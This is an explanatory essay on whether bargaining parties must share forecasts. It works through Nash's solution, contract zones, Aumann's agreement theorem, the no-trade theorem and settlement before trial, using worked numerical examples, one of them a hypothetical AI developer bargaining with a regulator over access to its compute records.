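# Whether bargaining over a deal requires the parties to share beliefs about its value

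## What a deal requires, and where forecasts enter

In economics, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties could both gain by cooperating, could do so in more than one way, and have to settle which. A buyer and a seller haggling over a house face one, as do a union and an employer, or two governments drafting a treaty. The value of most such deals depends on later events that nobody can be sure of at signing. Each party therefore has a forecast, meaning the probability it puts on an event that affects the deal's value, and the two forecasts often differ. When they do, the parties seem to be pricing different things, but whether they must first agree on one forecast depends on what a deal requires.

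### Nash's bargaining problem

The standard account comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much the chance to bargain should be worth to each of two people. His building block was the "anticipation", a state of expectation that may mix several outcomes, each with a probability. Someone who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring either a Buick or a Cadillac has a half-Buick, half-Cadillac anticipation. If a person ranks anticipations consistently (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and a few more conditions of this sort), then a number, the utility, can stand for how much the person wants each one. The utility of a mix is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities:

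u[pA + (1 − p)B] = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

Economists call this average the expected utility. The probability p is the place where a forecast enters the value of a deal.

With two people, each possible agreement can be represented as a pair of utilities, one for each person. Nash set both utilities to zero at the point where the two anticipate no cooperation. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, reduced the problem to the set of utility pairs the parties can reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they do not agree, called the disagreement point. A deal is a set of terms that both parties accept. Since either can refuse, neither will accept terms that give it less utility than it gets at the disagreement point.

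In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter a few small belongings. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. This leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5, each on his own scale. They trade because they value the items differently, so they don't need to agree first on what a pen is worth.

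Nash imposed some conditions to pick out one bargain among the many that help both people. No other available bargain should leave both of them better off, ruling out options they would not have chosen anyway should make no difference, and people in symmetrical positions should do equally well. Only the bargain that maximizes the product of their gains always meets these conditions. If the parties can pay each other in money, and each values every dollar the same, they split the profit equally. Peitler (2024) considers the formula flawed but describes it in *Rational Bargaining* as a common assumption in applied work on supplier prices, wages and what insurers pay hospitals.

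People who teach negotiation start from the same comparison. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, uses the term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" for whatever a party will do if it says no. A deal is possible only if each side prefers it to its own alternative, which may be to keep talking to the same counterpart while the counterpart runs out of cash, rather than walk away. Sebenius advises each party to set minimum terms worth at least the expected value of the whole course of action that would follow a "no". The disagreement point is therefore a forecast, and it is often unreliable.

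The contract zone is the set of terms that each party, by its own forecast, finds at least as good as no deal. Yildiz (2010) defines it formally in *Bargaining with Optimism*. Let U be the set of expected utility pairs that the parties can reach by agreeing, and let d be the pair of payoffs they expect without a deal, with each party forecasting its own payoff. The contract zone is every point of U at which both parties do at least as well as at d. If the zone is empty, there is no deal, however skilled the negotiators. Yildiz studies the case in which optimism on both sides empties it.

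That definition does not include a shared forecast. Nash's paper does use one, though he doesn't emphasize it. He applies the same probability p to both people when he mixes two-person anticipations. He also assumes that each person fully knows the other's tastes. Using a single p is harmless for a coin toss but is a substantive assumption for a court ruling or a drug trial, where the parties may disagree about the odds. Yildiz drops this assumption for the payoffs without a deal. The rest of Nash's method still works, because his formula uses pairs of utilities, and the arithmetic is the same whether the two numbers in a pair come from one forecast or two.

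### What the parties can disagree about

Parties can disagree about what a deal is worth for quite different reasons. One is that they disagree about what it will yield. Peitler's examples are firms that set a price between them without knowing what consumers will buy, and a union and an employer that fix a wage without knowing future inflation.

The parties may also agree about the deal but differ about what happens without it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies two players who know each other well, except that neither knows how good the other's fallback is. In the simplest example, the players must decide who gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. How good the 25 cents is for a player depends on that player's attitude to risk, which the other cannot see. If both know that a fifty-fifty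 lottery for the dollar is better for each of them than failing to agree, van Damme and Lang prove that any procedure that treats the players alike and never wastes the dollar must prescribe that lottery, whatever their attitudes to risk. So two parties can be uncertain about each other's fallback and still have a deal available that both prefer to no deal.

The narrowest disagreement is over the odds of a single event. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation exercises for language models, includes one in which an inventor licenses an invention to a firm, which can seek regulatory approval that would make the invention far more profitable. The firm thinks approval is unlikely, and the inventor is more hopeful. Because approval is a clearly defined event and both sides will later see whether it happened, they can make part of the payment depend on it (a contingent contract). The firm readily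 agrees to a bonus that it doesn't expect to pay, and the inventor values that bonus highly.

A disagreement about odds usually contributes to one of the broader disagreements. The inventor and the firm differ over what the licence will yield because they differ over how likely approval is. It still helps to isolate the event where possible, because two parties who accept the same payoffs for "approved" and "not approved" have only the probability of approval left to argue about.

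### Where different forecasts come from

A prior is the probability a party puts on an event before it receives private information, meaning facts the other party has not seen, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Two posteriors can differ because the parties have different private information. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

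In Aumann's variant, each person may make several tosses, and neither knows how many the other was allowed. Someone who got three heads in four tosses forecasts 2/3, as does someone who tossed once and got heads. A listener can no longer infer the evidence from the forecast alone, and might reasonably put more weight on his own tosses. In most negotiations, the parties know at most this much about the evidence behind each other's forecasts.

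Posteriors can also differ because the priors did, in which case the parties would still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, model people who differ in both their priors and their information. Each person starts with an estimate of an unknown quantity, receives a private, noisy signal of it, and announces a blend of the two. If everyone can see everyone else's starting estimate, they can work out the signals from the announcements, and any remaining disagreement comes from the priors. For example, if two people start 30 apart and each signal counts for as much as a starting estimate, pooling both signals leaves them 10 apart. If the starting estimates are hidden and unrelated to one another, listeners cannot tell evidence from prior opinion, and some of the evidence stays private no matter how many rounds of honest announcements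 there are.

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, notes that virtually all of game theory and information economics uses the common prior assumption, under which parties with the same information would hold the same probabilities. The argument for it, which Aumann credits to the game theorist John Harsanyi, is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists who let people have different tastes would not let them have different probabilities. No economist objects if Bill values a pen at 10 and Jack values it at 1. Presumably one answer is that the pen has no correct value for Bill and Jack to discover, whereas the drug will either win approval or not.

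Yildiz replies that many of the events that matter in bargaining happen only once. A lawyer can find out how often a judge sides with defendants, but that record settles little if the plaintiff thinks this case is special. The classical theorems showing that learning brings people's opinions together assume endlessly repeated experiments whose relation to the truth everyone knows, and negotiators have nothing like that. The argument seems right for one-off events but weaker for something like loan defaults, where both sides can look at thousands of past cases.

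The reason the parties' forecasts differ matters in bargaining. If one party has private information, disclosing that information can narrow the gap, and the party's willingness to sign may itself be a clue to what it knows. If the parties have different priors, disclosure may leave much of the gap in place. Real disagreements are probably a mixture of the two, and the parties may not know the proportions.

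A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a room may privately know that the instructor will be late, but this becomes common knowledge only when one of them announces it. According to Aumann, two people's forecasts become common knowledge if they tell each other their forecasts and trust each other. That trust is hard to establish in a negotiation, where each side has reasons to misstate its forecast. Aumann's theorem on what follows when forecasts are common knowledge is the natural place to look for an argument that bargainers must agree.

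### A developer and a regulator

A hypothetical case shows how different forecasts affect a contract zone. A regulator suspects that an AI developer may have broken a rule on large training runs. It wants access to the developer's compute records, which show how much computing power the developer used and for what. In return, it offers a concession, such as a quicker decision on a permit. All amounts are in the same units, and the regulator loses exactly as much from the concession as the developer gains.

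Opening the records costs the developer 10 in staff time and exposed secrets, and a further 100 if the regulator finds a breach. The regulator spends 10 on the inspection and gains 200 if it finds a breach. For simplicity, an inspection finds any breach that exists, both sides value a gamble at its average payoff, and each gets zero if there is no deal. Both sides accept these figures and disagree only about the probability of a breach.

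The developer puts the probability at 5%. It expects access to cost it 10 plus 5% of 100, so it needs a concession of at least 15. The regulator puts the probability at 40%. It expects access to be worth 40% of 200, minus 10 for the inspection, so it will concede up to 70. Both would accept any concession between 15 and 70. Nash's equal split would set the concession at 42.5, and each side would expect to gain 27.5.

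Each party will think the other has struck a bad bargain. The developer expects the access to be worth nothing to the regulator, which is giving up 42.5 for it, since 5% of 200 only just covers the inspection. The regulator expects the access to cost the developer 50 on average, more than the 42.5 the developer is accepting.

Now change the forecasts and leave everything else alone.

| Developer's forecast of a breach | Regulator's forecast of a breach | Least the developer will accept | Most the regulator will give | Contract zone |
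|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 15 | 70 | 15 to 70 |
| 40% | 40% | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 5% | 5% | 15 | 0 | none |
| 40% | 5% | 50 | 0 | none |

If the regulator persuades the developer to raise its forecast to 40%, the developer sees more risk in opening its records and increases its price, and the zone shrinks from 55 units wide to 20. If the developer persuades the regulator to lower its forecast to 5%, the zone disappears, because the regulator no longer sees any point in paying to inspect the records. If they meet halfway, at 22.5% each, the zone runs only from 32.5 to 35. In the last row the original forecasts are swapped, so the developer is worried and the regulator is relaxed, and no deal is possible there either.

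In general, the zone exists when the regulator's forecast is at least 10 percentage points plus half the developer's. If they share a forecast, it must be 20% or more. These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, but whatever the payoffs, sharing a forecast is not the same as having a deal. A developer and a regulator who both forecast 5% have no possible deal, while the widest zone in the table is for a pair whose forecasts are 35 points apart.

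## What theorems on common knowledge rule out

Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior cannot hold different forecasts once those forecasts are common knowledge between them. This seems to be an obstacle to deals between parties whose forecasts differ as widely as the developer's and the regulator's, and later theorems extend the argument to bets and trades. These theorems are the best support for the view that bargainers must agree on a forecast before they can deal, so their exact conditions matter.

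### Aumann's theorem

Aumann considers two people who assign the same prior probabilities to a finite list of possible states of the world, one of which is the actual state. Each person then learns something, which Aumann describes with an information partition, a division of the list into cells. A person finds out which cell contains the actual state but cannot tell the states inside that cell apart. Each person knows how the other's partition divides the list, though not which cell the other has learned. Aumann proved that if the two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

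An example from Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, makes this easier to follow. Two agents (the paper numbers them, but call them Ann and Bob) care which of two outcomes will happen. There is also a signal, a number from 1 to 5, which affects nobody's wealth but has a statistical link to the outcome. Ann and Bob share this prior:

| Signal | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
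|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Neither will see the signal exactly. Their forecast of outcome 1 depends on the cell they land in:

| Person | What the person learns | Prior chance of learning it | Forecast of outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | signal is 1 or 2 | 0.45 | 5/9 |
| Ann | signal is 3 or 4 | 0.30 | 2/3 |
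| Ann | signal is 5 | 0.25 | 1/5 |
| Bob | signal is 1 | 0.25 | 4/5 |
| Bob | signal is 2 or 3 | 0.30 | 1/3 |
| Bob | signal is 4 or 5 | 0.45 | 4/9 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann forecasts 2/3 and Bob forecasts 1/3. This does not contradict the theorem, because their forecasts are not common knowledge. Ann thinks the signal may be 4. If it were 4, Bob would think it might be 5, and if it were 5, Ann's forecast would be 1/5. So Ann cannot rule out that Bob thinks her forecast might be 1/5. A similar chain runs from 3 through 2 to 1. These chains link all five signals, so it is common knowledge only that the signal is somewhere from 1 to 5.

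The proof uses the set of states that such chains can reach from the actual one. Call that set M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the steps, which in plain terms are these:

1. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, and also of whole cells of Bob's. A chain that reaches one state in a cell reaches the rest of that cell too.
2. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's forecast of event A is q. Then her forecast is q in every one of her cells inside M. Otherwise some chain would lead to a state in which she forecasts something else.
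3. In each of those cells, P(A and cell) = q × P(cell). Adding these up over all the cells gives P(A and M) = q × P(M), so q = P(A given M).
4. The same steps show that Bob's forecast, r, equals P(A given M). Ann and Bob use the same P, so q = r.

Step 4 requires the common prior. If Ann and Bob had different priors, each forecast would equal that person's own P(A given M), and the two could differ.

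The table also shows the averaging in step 3. Ann's three forecasts, weighted by the chance of each cell, average 1/2, and so do Bob's. If Ann made the same forecast whatever she learned, that forecast would have to be 1/2.

### How announcing forecasts produces agreement

Suppose Ann and Bob now tell each other their forecasts and believe each other. Ann makes a different forecast in each of her cells, so Bob can infer from her 2/3 that she has learned "3 or 4". He has learned "2 or 3", so the signal must be 3. Ann works this out from his 1/3 in the same way. The two outcomes are equally likely in the row for signal 3, so both change their forecasts to 1/2.

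Ann and Bob each treat the other's forecast as evidence of what the other has seen, so their move to 1/2 is not a compromise, even though 1/2 is midway between 2/3 and 1/3. If the signal had been 4, Ann would have announced 2/3 and Bob 4/9, and both would have moved to 3/4, which is higher than either opening forecast.

The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two people who share a prior over finitely many states will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their forecasts and updating on what they hear. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains why the updating has to stop. An announcement that tells the listener anything new splits at least one of the listener's cells, which are the sets of states the listener cannot tell apart. Cells never merge again, because an ideal reasoner forgets nothing, and finitely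 many states allow only finitely many splits. When no more splits occur, each person can predict what the other will say, so the forecasts are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem makes them equal.

Agreement may take a long time. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall from their earlier paper that, for any number n, two people can each repeat a different forecast for n rounds and then suddenly agree. They also prove that almost any finite exchange of forecasts could open a rational dialogue between people with the same prior. The exception is an exchange in which someone claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one example, two people announce 1/4 four times in a row between them and then jump to 3/4. So two negotiators who have spent a week repeating the same two numbers may still share a prior.

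Reaching agreement also doesn't guarantee that beliefs become more accurate. In *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) describe two scientists who both give a false proposition a 75% chance of being true. Each runs one experiment, and they then exchange forecasts until they agree on 78%.

Two people can also agree without learning everything the other knows. Suppose each rolls a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, both put the chance that the dice match at 1/6. They agree from the start and learn nothing from each other's forecasts, although sharing their rolls would settle the question. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* uses this example to explain one of the paper's propositions. According to the review, such cases are rare in a sense, because with slightly loaded dice each forecast would reveal the roll.

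Aaronson derives a further consequence that gives a rough test for real disputes. If Ann shares a prior with Bob and expects his next forecast to be higher than hers, she should already have raised her own. She therefore cannot predict whether his next forecast will be above or below hers. Few real disagreements are like this. In most disputes between a regulator and a firm, each side could confidently predict the direction in which the other's next estimate will differ from its own. This is decent evidence that something besides honestly reported private information keeps their forecasts apart, such as different priors or misreporting.

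### Why the other side's willingness to bet is bad news

Ann and Bob's opening forecasts seem to give them an opportunity to bet. Suppose that, before they have exchanged forecasts, someone proposes a bet in which Bob pays Ann a dollar if outcome 1 happens and Ann pays Bob a dollar if outcome 2 happens. The signal is 3. Milgrom and Stokey work through three levels of reasoning.

If both are naive, they look only at their own forecasts. Ann gives outcome 1 a probability of 2/3, and Bob gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3. Each expects to gain 33 cents, so they bet.

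With what the paper calls first-order sophistication, Ann also considers what she can learn from Bob's acceptance. She knows that the signal is 3 or 4. Bob gives outcome 2 a probability of 2/3 if the signal is 3 and 5/9 if it is 4. He would accept either way, so she learns nothing from his acceptance. Bob reasons the same way about Ann. They still bet, and each expects to gain.

Under rational expectations, each also takes the other's inferences into account. Bob would refuse if he had learned that the signal is 1, because outcome 1 would then be 80% likely. So if Ann had learned "1 or 2", she would infer from Bob's acceptance that the signal is 2, where she has only a 1/4 chance of winning, and she would refuse. Ann would also refuse if she had learned that the signal is 5, so by the same argument Bob would refuse if he had learned "4 or 5".

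At signal 3, Ann has learned "3 or 4" and knows that Bob will accept only if he has learned "2 or 3". The bet can go through only if the signal is 3, where it is an even gamble, so neither expects to gain. If they dislike risk even slightly, both decline.

Two people can reach the same result by talking. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius 1982) models a pair who discuss a possible contingent agreement and share some of their private information as they go. If they have a common prior and their information partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough information to make it unacceptable.

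Ann and Bob's bet shows how this can happen. Ann answers first that she would take the bet, which tells Bob that the signal is not 5. Bob says he would take it too, which tells Ann that the signal is not 1 or 4. He would have refused at 1, and also at 4, because with 5 excluded he would have known that the signal was 4. Ann can now tell that the signal is 3 and the bet is worth nothing to her, so she backs out. Bob still cannot tell 2 from 3, since Ann would have backed out at 2 as well. He still gives himself a 2/3 chance of winning, so their forecasts differ even though the discussion has ended the bet.

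### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey generalize this from a one-dollar bet to any trade among any number of people. Their opening example is a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. The theorem has four conditions:

- The traders are averse to risk, or at least do not seek it out.
- The starting position is efficient. By the traders' own priors, no trade whose terms depend on the outcomes could make one of them better off without making another worse off.
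- The traders' beliefs are concordant.
- When the trade happens, it is common knowledge that it is feasible and that everyone is willing.

Under these conditions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade. Everyone is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade, and if all of them strictly dislike risk, they cannot agree on any trade. The economist Milton Harris named this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about not wanting to join any club that would accept him as a member.

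People have concordant beliefs if they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if an outcome were true, even if they differ on how likely the outcome is. In Ann and Bob's table, the five signals have chances of 40%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 10% if outcome 1 is true, and 10%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 40% if outcome 2 is true. Someone could accept all ten numbers but initially give outcome 1 a 20% chance, while Ann gives it 50%. Signal 1 is four times as likely under outcome 1 as under outcome 2. If both people saw it, Ann would move from 50% to 80% and the other person from 20% to 50%, so they would still disagree on how likely outcome 1 is.

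The no-trade theorem, unlike Aumann's, does not require a common prior. The traders may have different priors about the outcomes, but since the starting position is efficient, they have already made any bets that those differences made worthwhile, perhaps in an earlier round of trading. The theorem is about whether new private information gives them a reason to trade again.

For the proof, suppose it were common knowledge that everyone was willing to make some trade and that somebody expected to gain. In every cell inside the set M from before, each trader expects not to lose. Before anyone had learned anything, the traders could therefore have agreed to make this trade if the state turned out to lie in M and to do nothing otherwise. Averaging over cells preserves these expectations, so nobody would have expected to lose from this agreement and somebody would have expected to gain.

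This trade might pay different amounts for different signals, so we can replace its payment in each outcome with the average over the signals. Concordant traders all compute the same average, and risk-averse traders like the averaged trade at least as much as the original. The averaged trade depends only on the outcome and would have improved on the starting position, which is impossible because that position was efficient.

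Ann and Bob's bet fails for this reason. Ann expects to gain 11 cents if she learns "1 or 2" and 33 cents if she learns "3 or 4", but to lose 60 cents if she learns "5". Weighted by their probabilities, these amounts sum to zero. A bet with zero expected value to her beforehand cannot have positive expected value in every cell.

The economist John Marshall had argued that a trader with private information is small enough to profit from it without moving prices much. Milgrom and Stokey reply that a trader with new information is never small if the others have rational expectations, because any attempt to use the information moves prices. Prices can move without any trade. In Ann and Bob's example, if markets reopened after signal 1 and prices fully reflected what they both knew, the price of a claim on outcome 1 relative to one on outcome 2 would quadruple. A change in the terms on offer can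 therefore be informative even when nobody has signed anything.

When everyone hears the news, the theorem holds even without concordance, as long as people agree on how much more likely the news is under one outcome than under another. If they disagree about that, the announcement gives them a reason to trade. Two parties who interpret the same audit report differently may therefore find a deal that was not available before the report came out.

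### Deals that the theorems leave standing

The no-trade theorem's efficiency condition usually fails in negotiations, because the parties negotiate when both could do better. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Bill and Jack's barter in Nash's paper, where the gains come from different tastes.

Part of the developer's deal with the regulator is also a bet. If both put the chance of a breach at 40%, the whole 20-unit contract zone is a real gain. If the developer puts it at 5% and the regulator at 40%, the total gain appears to be 55. By the regulator's forecast, 20 of that is a real gain and 35 comes from betting on whether there was a breach. By the developer's forecast, access alone loses 15 and the bet gains 70.

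If the two share a prior and differ only in what they have seen, the part of the gain that comes from betting may disappear, because the developer's readiness to sign may give the regulator a reason to lower its forecast. This problem doesn't arise if neither side has private information and they disagree only because their priors differ. Suppose the developer offers to pay 100 if an inspection finds a breach, in return for 22.5 now. If the developer puts the chance of such a finding at 5% and the regulator puts it at 40%, each expects to gain 17.5. Their forecasts can become common knowledge without either of them wanting to back out.

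Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, worked out in general which differences in priors allow trade in which settings. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, restates the central result. He calls a bet acceptable if no party expects to lose by it, whatever that party has learned, and at least one party expects to gain in at least one case. For risk-neutral parties with finitely many possible pieces of information, there is no acceptable bet if and only if they have a common prior. It was already known that a common prior rules out acceptable bets. Morris proved the converse in his 1991 thesis, showing that parties without a common prior always have some bet they could accept. The 1994 paper includes this result as a lemma in the appendix.

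The "common prior" in this result is a single distribution that would yield each party's forecast for every piece of information it might receive, and parties can have one in this sense even if they started out disagreeing. Suppose Ann had thought signal 5 had a 50% chance, where Bob thought 25%, and had scaled down the other signals in proportion. She would have started out giving outcome 1 a 40% chance and Bob 50%, and they could have bet on that. But once she has learned her cell, her forecast is still 5/9, 2/3 or 1/5, and no bet is acceptable to both. So a difference in priors that supports a bet may no longer support one after one side has looked at its evidence.

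The same differences in priors may also allow a deal under one set of contract terms and not under another. Fewer bets are possible if the parties can bet only on the outcome, and not on what each other has learned. Fewer still are possible if the terms depend on private information that each party must be given a reason to report truthfully.

Private information can also get in the way of bets between people with different priors, because each has to worry about what the other has seen. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, considers two such people. Each will bet on or against an event if the odds are good enough, but has a range of odds in between at which they will not bet either way. This holds if the possible signals vary smoothly and fails in models like Ann and Bob's, where there are only a few signals. The direction of trade, however, comes from how people disagree,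 and private information does not seem to determine it. Gagnon-Bartsch, in *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, finds that if trade in one direction benefits both sides, it can still do so after they share their information with each other.

Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, shows that disagreement under common knowledge has a limit even without a common prior. This counters a warning sometimes made by defenders of the common prior, that a model without one can produce any result. He defines a prior distance ε, between 0 and 1, which measures how far two people's posteriors are from having come from one prior. It is zero exactly when a common prior exists. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most ε.

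A similar limit applies to betting. If the best and worst results of a bet are 100 apart, it cannot be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain more than 50 × ε. For a developer at 5% and a regulator at 40% with no private information, ε is 0.35, so the limit is 17.5 each, exactly what their side bet gives them. They would not make the bet if drawing it up and enforcing it cost each side more than that. The distance also shrinks as people learn more, so sharing information can reduce the gains from betting even if the parties never reach the same forecast.

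### The dispute over the common prior

In his 1995 paper on the common prior assumption, Morris gives what he considers perhaps the most compelling argument against it. If people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree about anything, whatever private information they started with. But apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so a theory built on the assumption will miss important features of the world. The argument is persuasive when applied to real negotiators, though it depends on Aumann's other conditions as well as on the common prior.

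In 1998, Faruk Gul disputed Aumann's case for assuming a common prior. Gul argued that in many cases there was never a time before anyone had information. An observer can see only people's current forecasts, and some sets of forecasts could not have come from any common prior. According to Hellman, later work has shown that, in a precise mathematical sense, almost none could have.

One response is to define the common prior by what people's current forecasts imply, without supposing that anyone ever held it. Morris's result makes this possible, since people have a common prior in his sense exactly when no bet is acceptable to them. But Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, find that even this weaker idea fails when there are infinitely many states. They construct two cases in which the same probability distributions could serve as a prior for both players,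 yet an acceptable bet exists in only one of them, so no shared distribution can explain the difference. The equivalence with betting survives in an extended form, and they would prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior.

The economist Robin Hanson defends the common-prior assumption on different grounds. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he argues that people are not free to choose their probabilities the way they are free to have tastes, such as liking pens, because calling an event unlikely is different from saying that one cares little about it. He also argues that a prior must have come from somewhere, and concludes in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that two people with different priors must also disagree about how they came to have them. Aaronson describes a related argument by Hanson and Tyler Cowen that a thorough Bayesian's prior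 should allow for the possibility of having been the other person.

Suppose the regulator's officials admit that they expect breaches because they trained as inspectors, and that with the developer's training they would have put the chance at 5%. Insisting on 40% is then awkward unless they think inspectors' training is the better guide. Often they will think so, and they may be right. Hanson's argument seems to make different priors harder to justify without making them rare.

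### How much common knowledge negotiators have

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman accepts the common prior for the sake of argument and finds the weak point in other assumptions. He lists four that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by the standard rule, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody ever updates on something false.

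Lederman then weakens each assumption in turn. In each of his examples, the two people share a prior, update correctly, know what they know and have learned only truths, but one of these facts is not common knowledge. Their forecasts differ even though the forecasts are common knowledge. The usual argument for the common prior, from shared evidence, supports only the claim that rational people share a prior. It gives no reason to think they know which prior they share.

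This gives a reply to Morris's argument from public disagreement. Jurors who have debated a long trial may know each other's views thoroughly and still disagree because they are unsure of each other's reasoning, even if they had the same priors and reasoned well.

Some of the theorems' conclusions hold even when people make mistakes in handling information. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, works out which errors people can make and still be unable to agree to disagree, and which they can make without it ever being common knowledge that they are speculating against each other. The conditions differ, but both require that nobody ever rule out the actual state. A negotiator who overconfidently dismisses a possibility that turns out to be true violates that requirement.

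Aaronson points out that people lose track after three or four levels of "I know that you know". In a game where everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, perfectly rational players would all guess 0, but against ordinary people a good guess is about 20. So negotiators probably don't often reach common knowledge of each other's forecasts.

Common knowledge that both sides find a deal acceptable is easier to establish. Each side sees the other sign, and sees that the other has seen it, and neither has to state a probability. Even then, the theorems apply only if the parties work out what that willingness implies. In the first-order case, Ann and Bob end their reasoning one step too early and bet at signal 3, each wrongly expecting to gain. If they are naive, they also bet at signals 2 and 4, where Ann loses 50 cents on average at 2 and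 Bob loses the same at 4.

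## Bargaining models in which the parties know their forecasts differ

Bargaining theorists often don't try to explain why two parties' forecasts differ. They assume different priors, so that each party can know the other's forecast and keep its own without contradicting Aumann's theorem, and then ask whether the two will reach a deal. The answer depends on what the forecasts are about. In the developer's deal with the regulator, the parties differ about what the records will show, and this widens the contract zone. Differences about what will happen without a deal, or about who will have the stronger bargaining position next month, can prevent one.

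### Settling before trial

The standard example is a lawsuit. William Landes (1971), Richard Posner (1972) and Steven Shavell (1982) analyzed versions of it, and Yildiz sets out the basic model. A plaintiff sues a defendant for a sum J. If they don't settle, a judge orders the defendant to pay either J or nothing, and each side pays its own legal costs, c₁ for the plaintiff and c₂ for the defendant. The plaintiff's chance of winning is p₁ in the plaintiff's view and p₂ in the defendant's.

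The plaintiff expects p₁J − c₁ from a trial and will not settle for less. The defendant expects a trial to cost p₂J + c₂ and will not pay more. If both sides are neutral about risk, they have no contract zone when

p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂) / J

Settlement fails only when the gap between the two forecasts exceeds the combined cost of a trial divided by the sum at stake. Suppose the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 80%, the defendant puts it at 40%, the stake is 100 and each side's costs are 15. The plaintiff will accept no less than 65 and the defendant will pay at most 55, so they go to court. The gap is 40 percentage points, while their combined costs are only 30% of the stake. If the plaintiff's forecast were 65%, any settlement from 50 to 55 would suit both, although their forecasts would still be 25 points apart. With the same costs and a stake of 1,000, a gap of more than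 3 points would send them to court.

Whatever the judge decides, the two would have done better to settle. If the plaintiff wins, a settlement of 100 would have saved each side 15, and if the plaintiff loses, so would a settlement of zero. Before the ruling, though, the plaintiff expects to gain 65 from the trial and the defendant expects to lose only 55. Their expectations add up to 10, while the gains and losses from any settlement add up to zero. The trial is in effect a bet on the ruling, and both sides think the bet is worth the 30 they will spend on lawyers. (Some litigants go to trial after signing a contract that limits how much either can win or lose.)

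The developer and the regulator can get into the same position. Suppose that, if they don't sign, the regulator will ask a court to make the developer open its records without a concession in return. The regulator is 90% sure that the court would agree, the developer puts the chance at 20%, and the case would cost each side 2. The regulator values access at 70, based on its own forecast of a breach, so it expects to gain 61 in court and will concede at most 9 for a deal. The developer expects access to cost it 15, so it expects to lose 5 in court and needs a concession of at least 10. There is therefore no contract zone, although there was one from 15 to 70 when the regulator could not go to court.

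If both parties put the court's chance of agreeing at 50%, any concession from 5.5 to 37 would suit them, even though they still disagree about the breach. Sharing a forecast of the court case therefore restores the bargaining zone, whereas sharing a forecast of the breach would shrink or remove the original one. Of these two forecasts, the advice to "agree on the facts first" is right only for the court case.

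When the main uncertainty is how the judge will rule, risk-averse parties find a trial less attractive, which widens the contract zone. The court's rules also matter, and Yildiz credits Andreoni and Madoff (2007) with showing that winner-take-all rules magnify the effect of optimism. Suppose a trial costs each side 15, and the plaintiff expects the judge to end up 60% convinced while the defendant expects 40%. If the judge awards the full 100 whenever he is more than half convinced, each side is sure of winning, so the plaintiff wants at least 85 and the defendant will pay at most 15. If the judge instead awards 60 when he is 60% convinced and 40 when he is 40% convinced, the plaintiff wants at least 45 and the defendant will pay up to 55, so they can settle.

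In labor disputes, an arbitrator may have to choose one side's final offer or may be free to pick any figure. Farber and Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism alone could not explain why more disputes settle when the arbitrator has to choose an offer.

### Disagreeing about who will have the upper hand

In a lawsuit, the judge can impose an outcome on both parties, but in many other negotiations, whatever a party gets later still requires the other's consent. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz asks whether optimism still blocks a deal in such negotiations.

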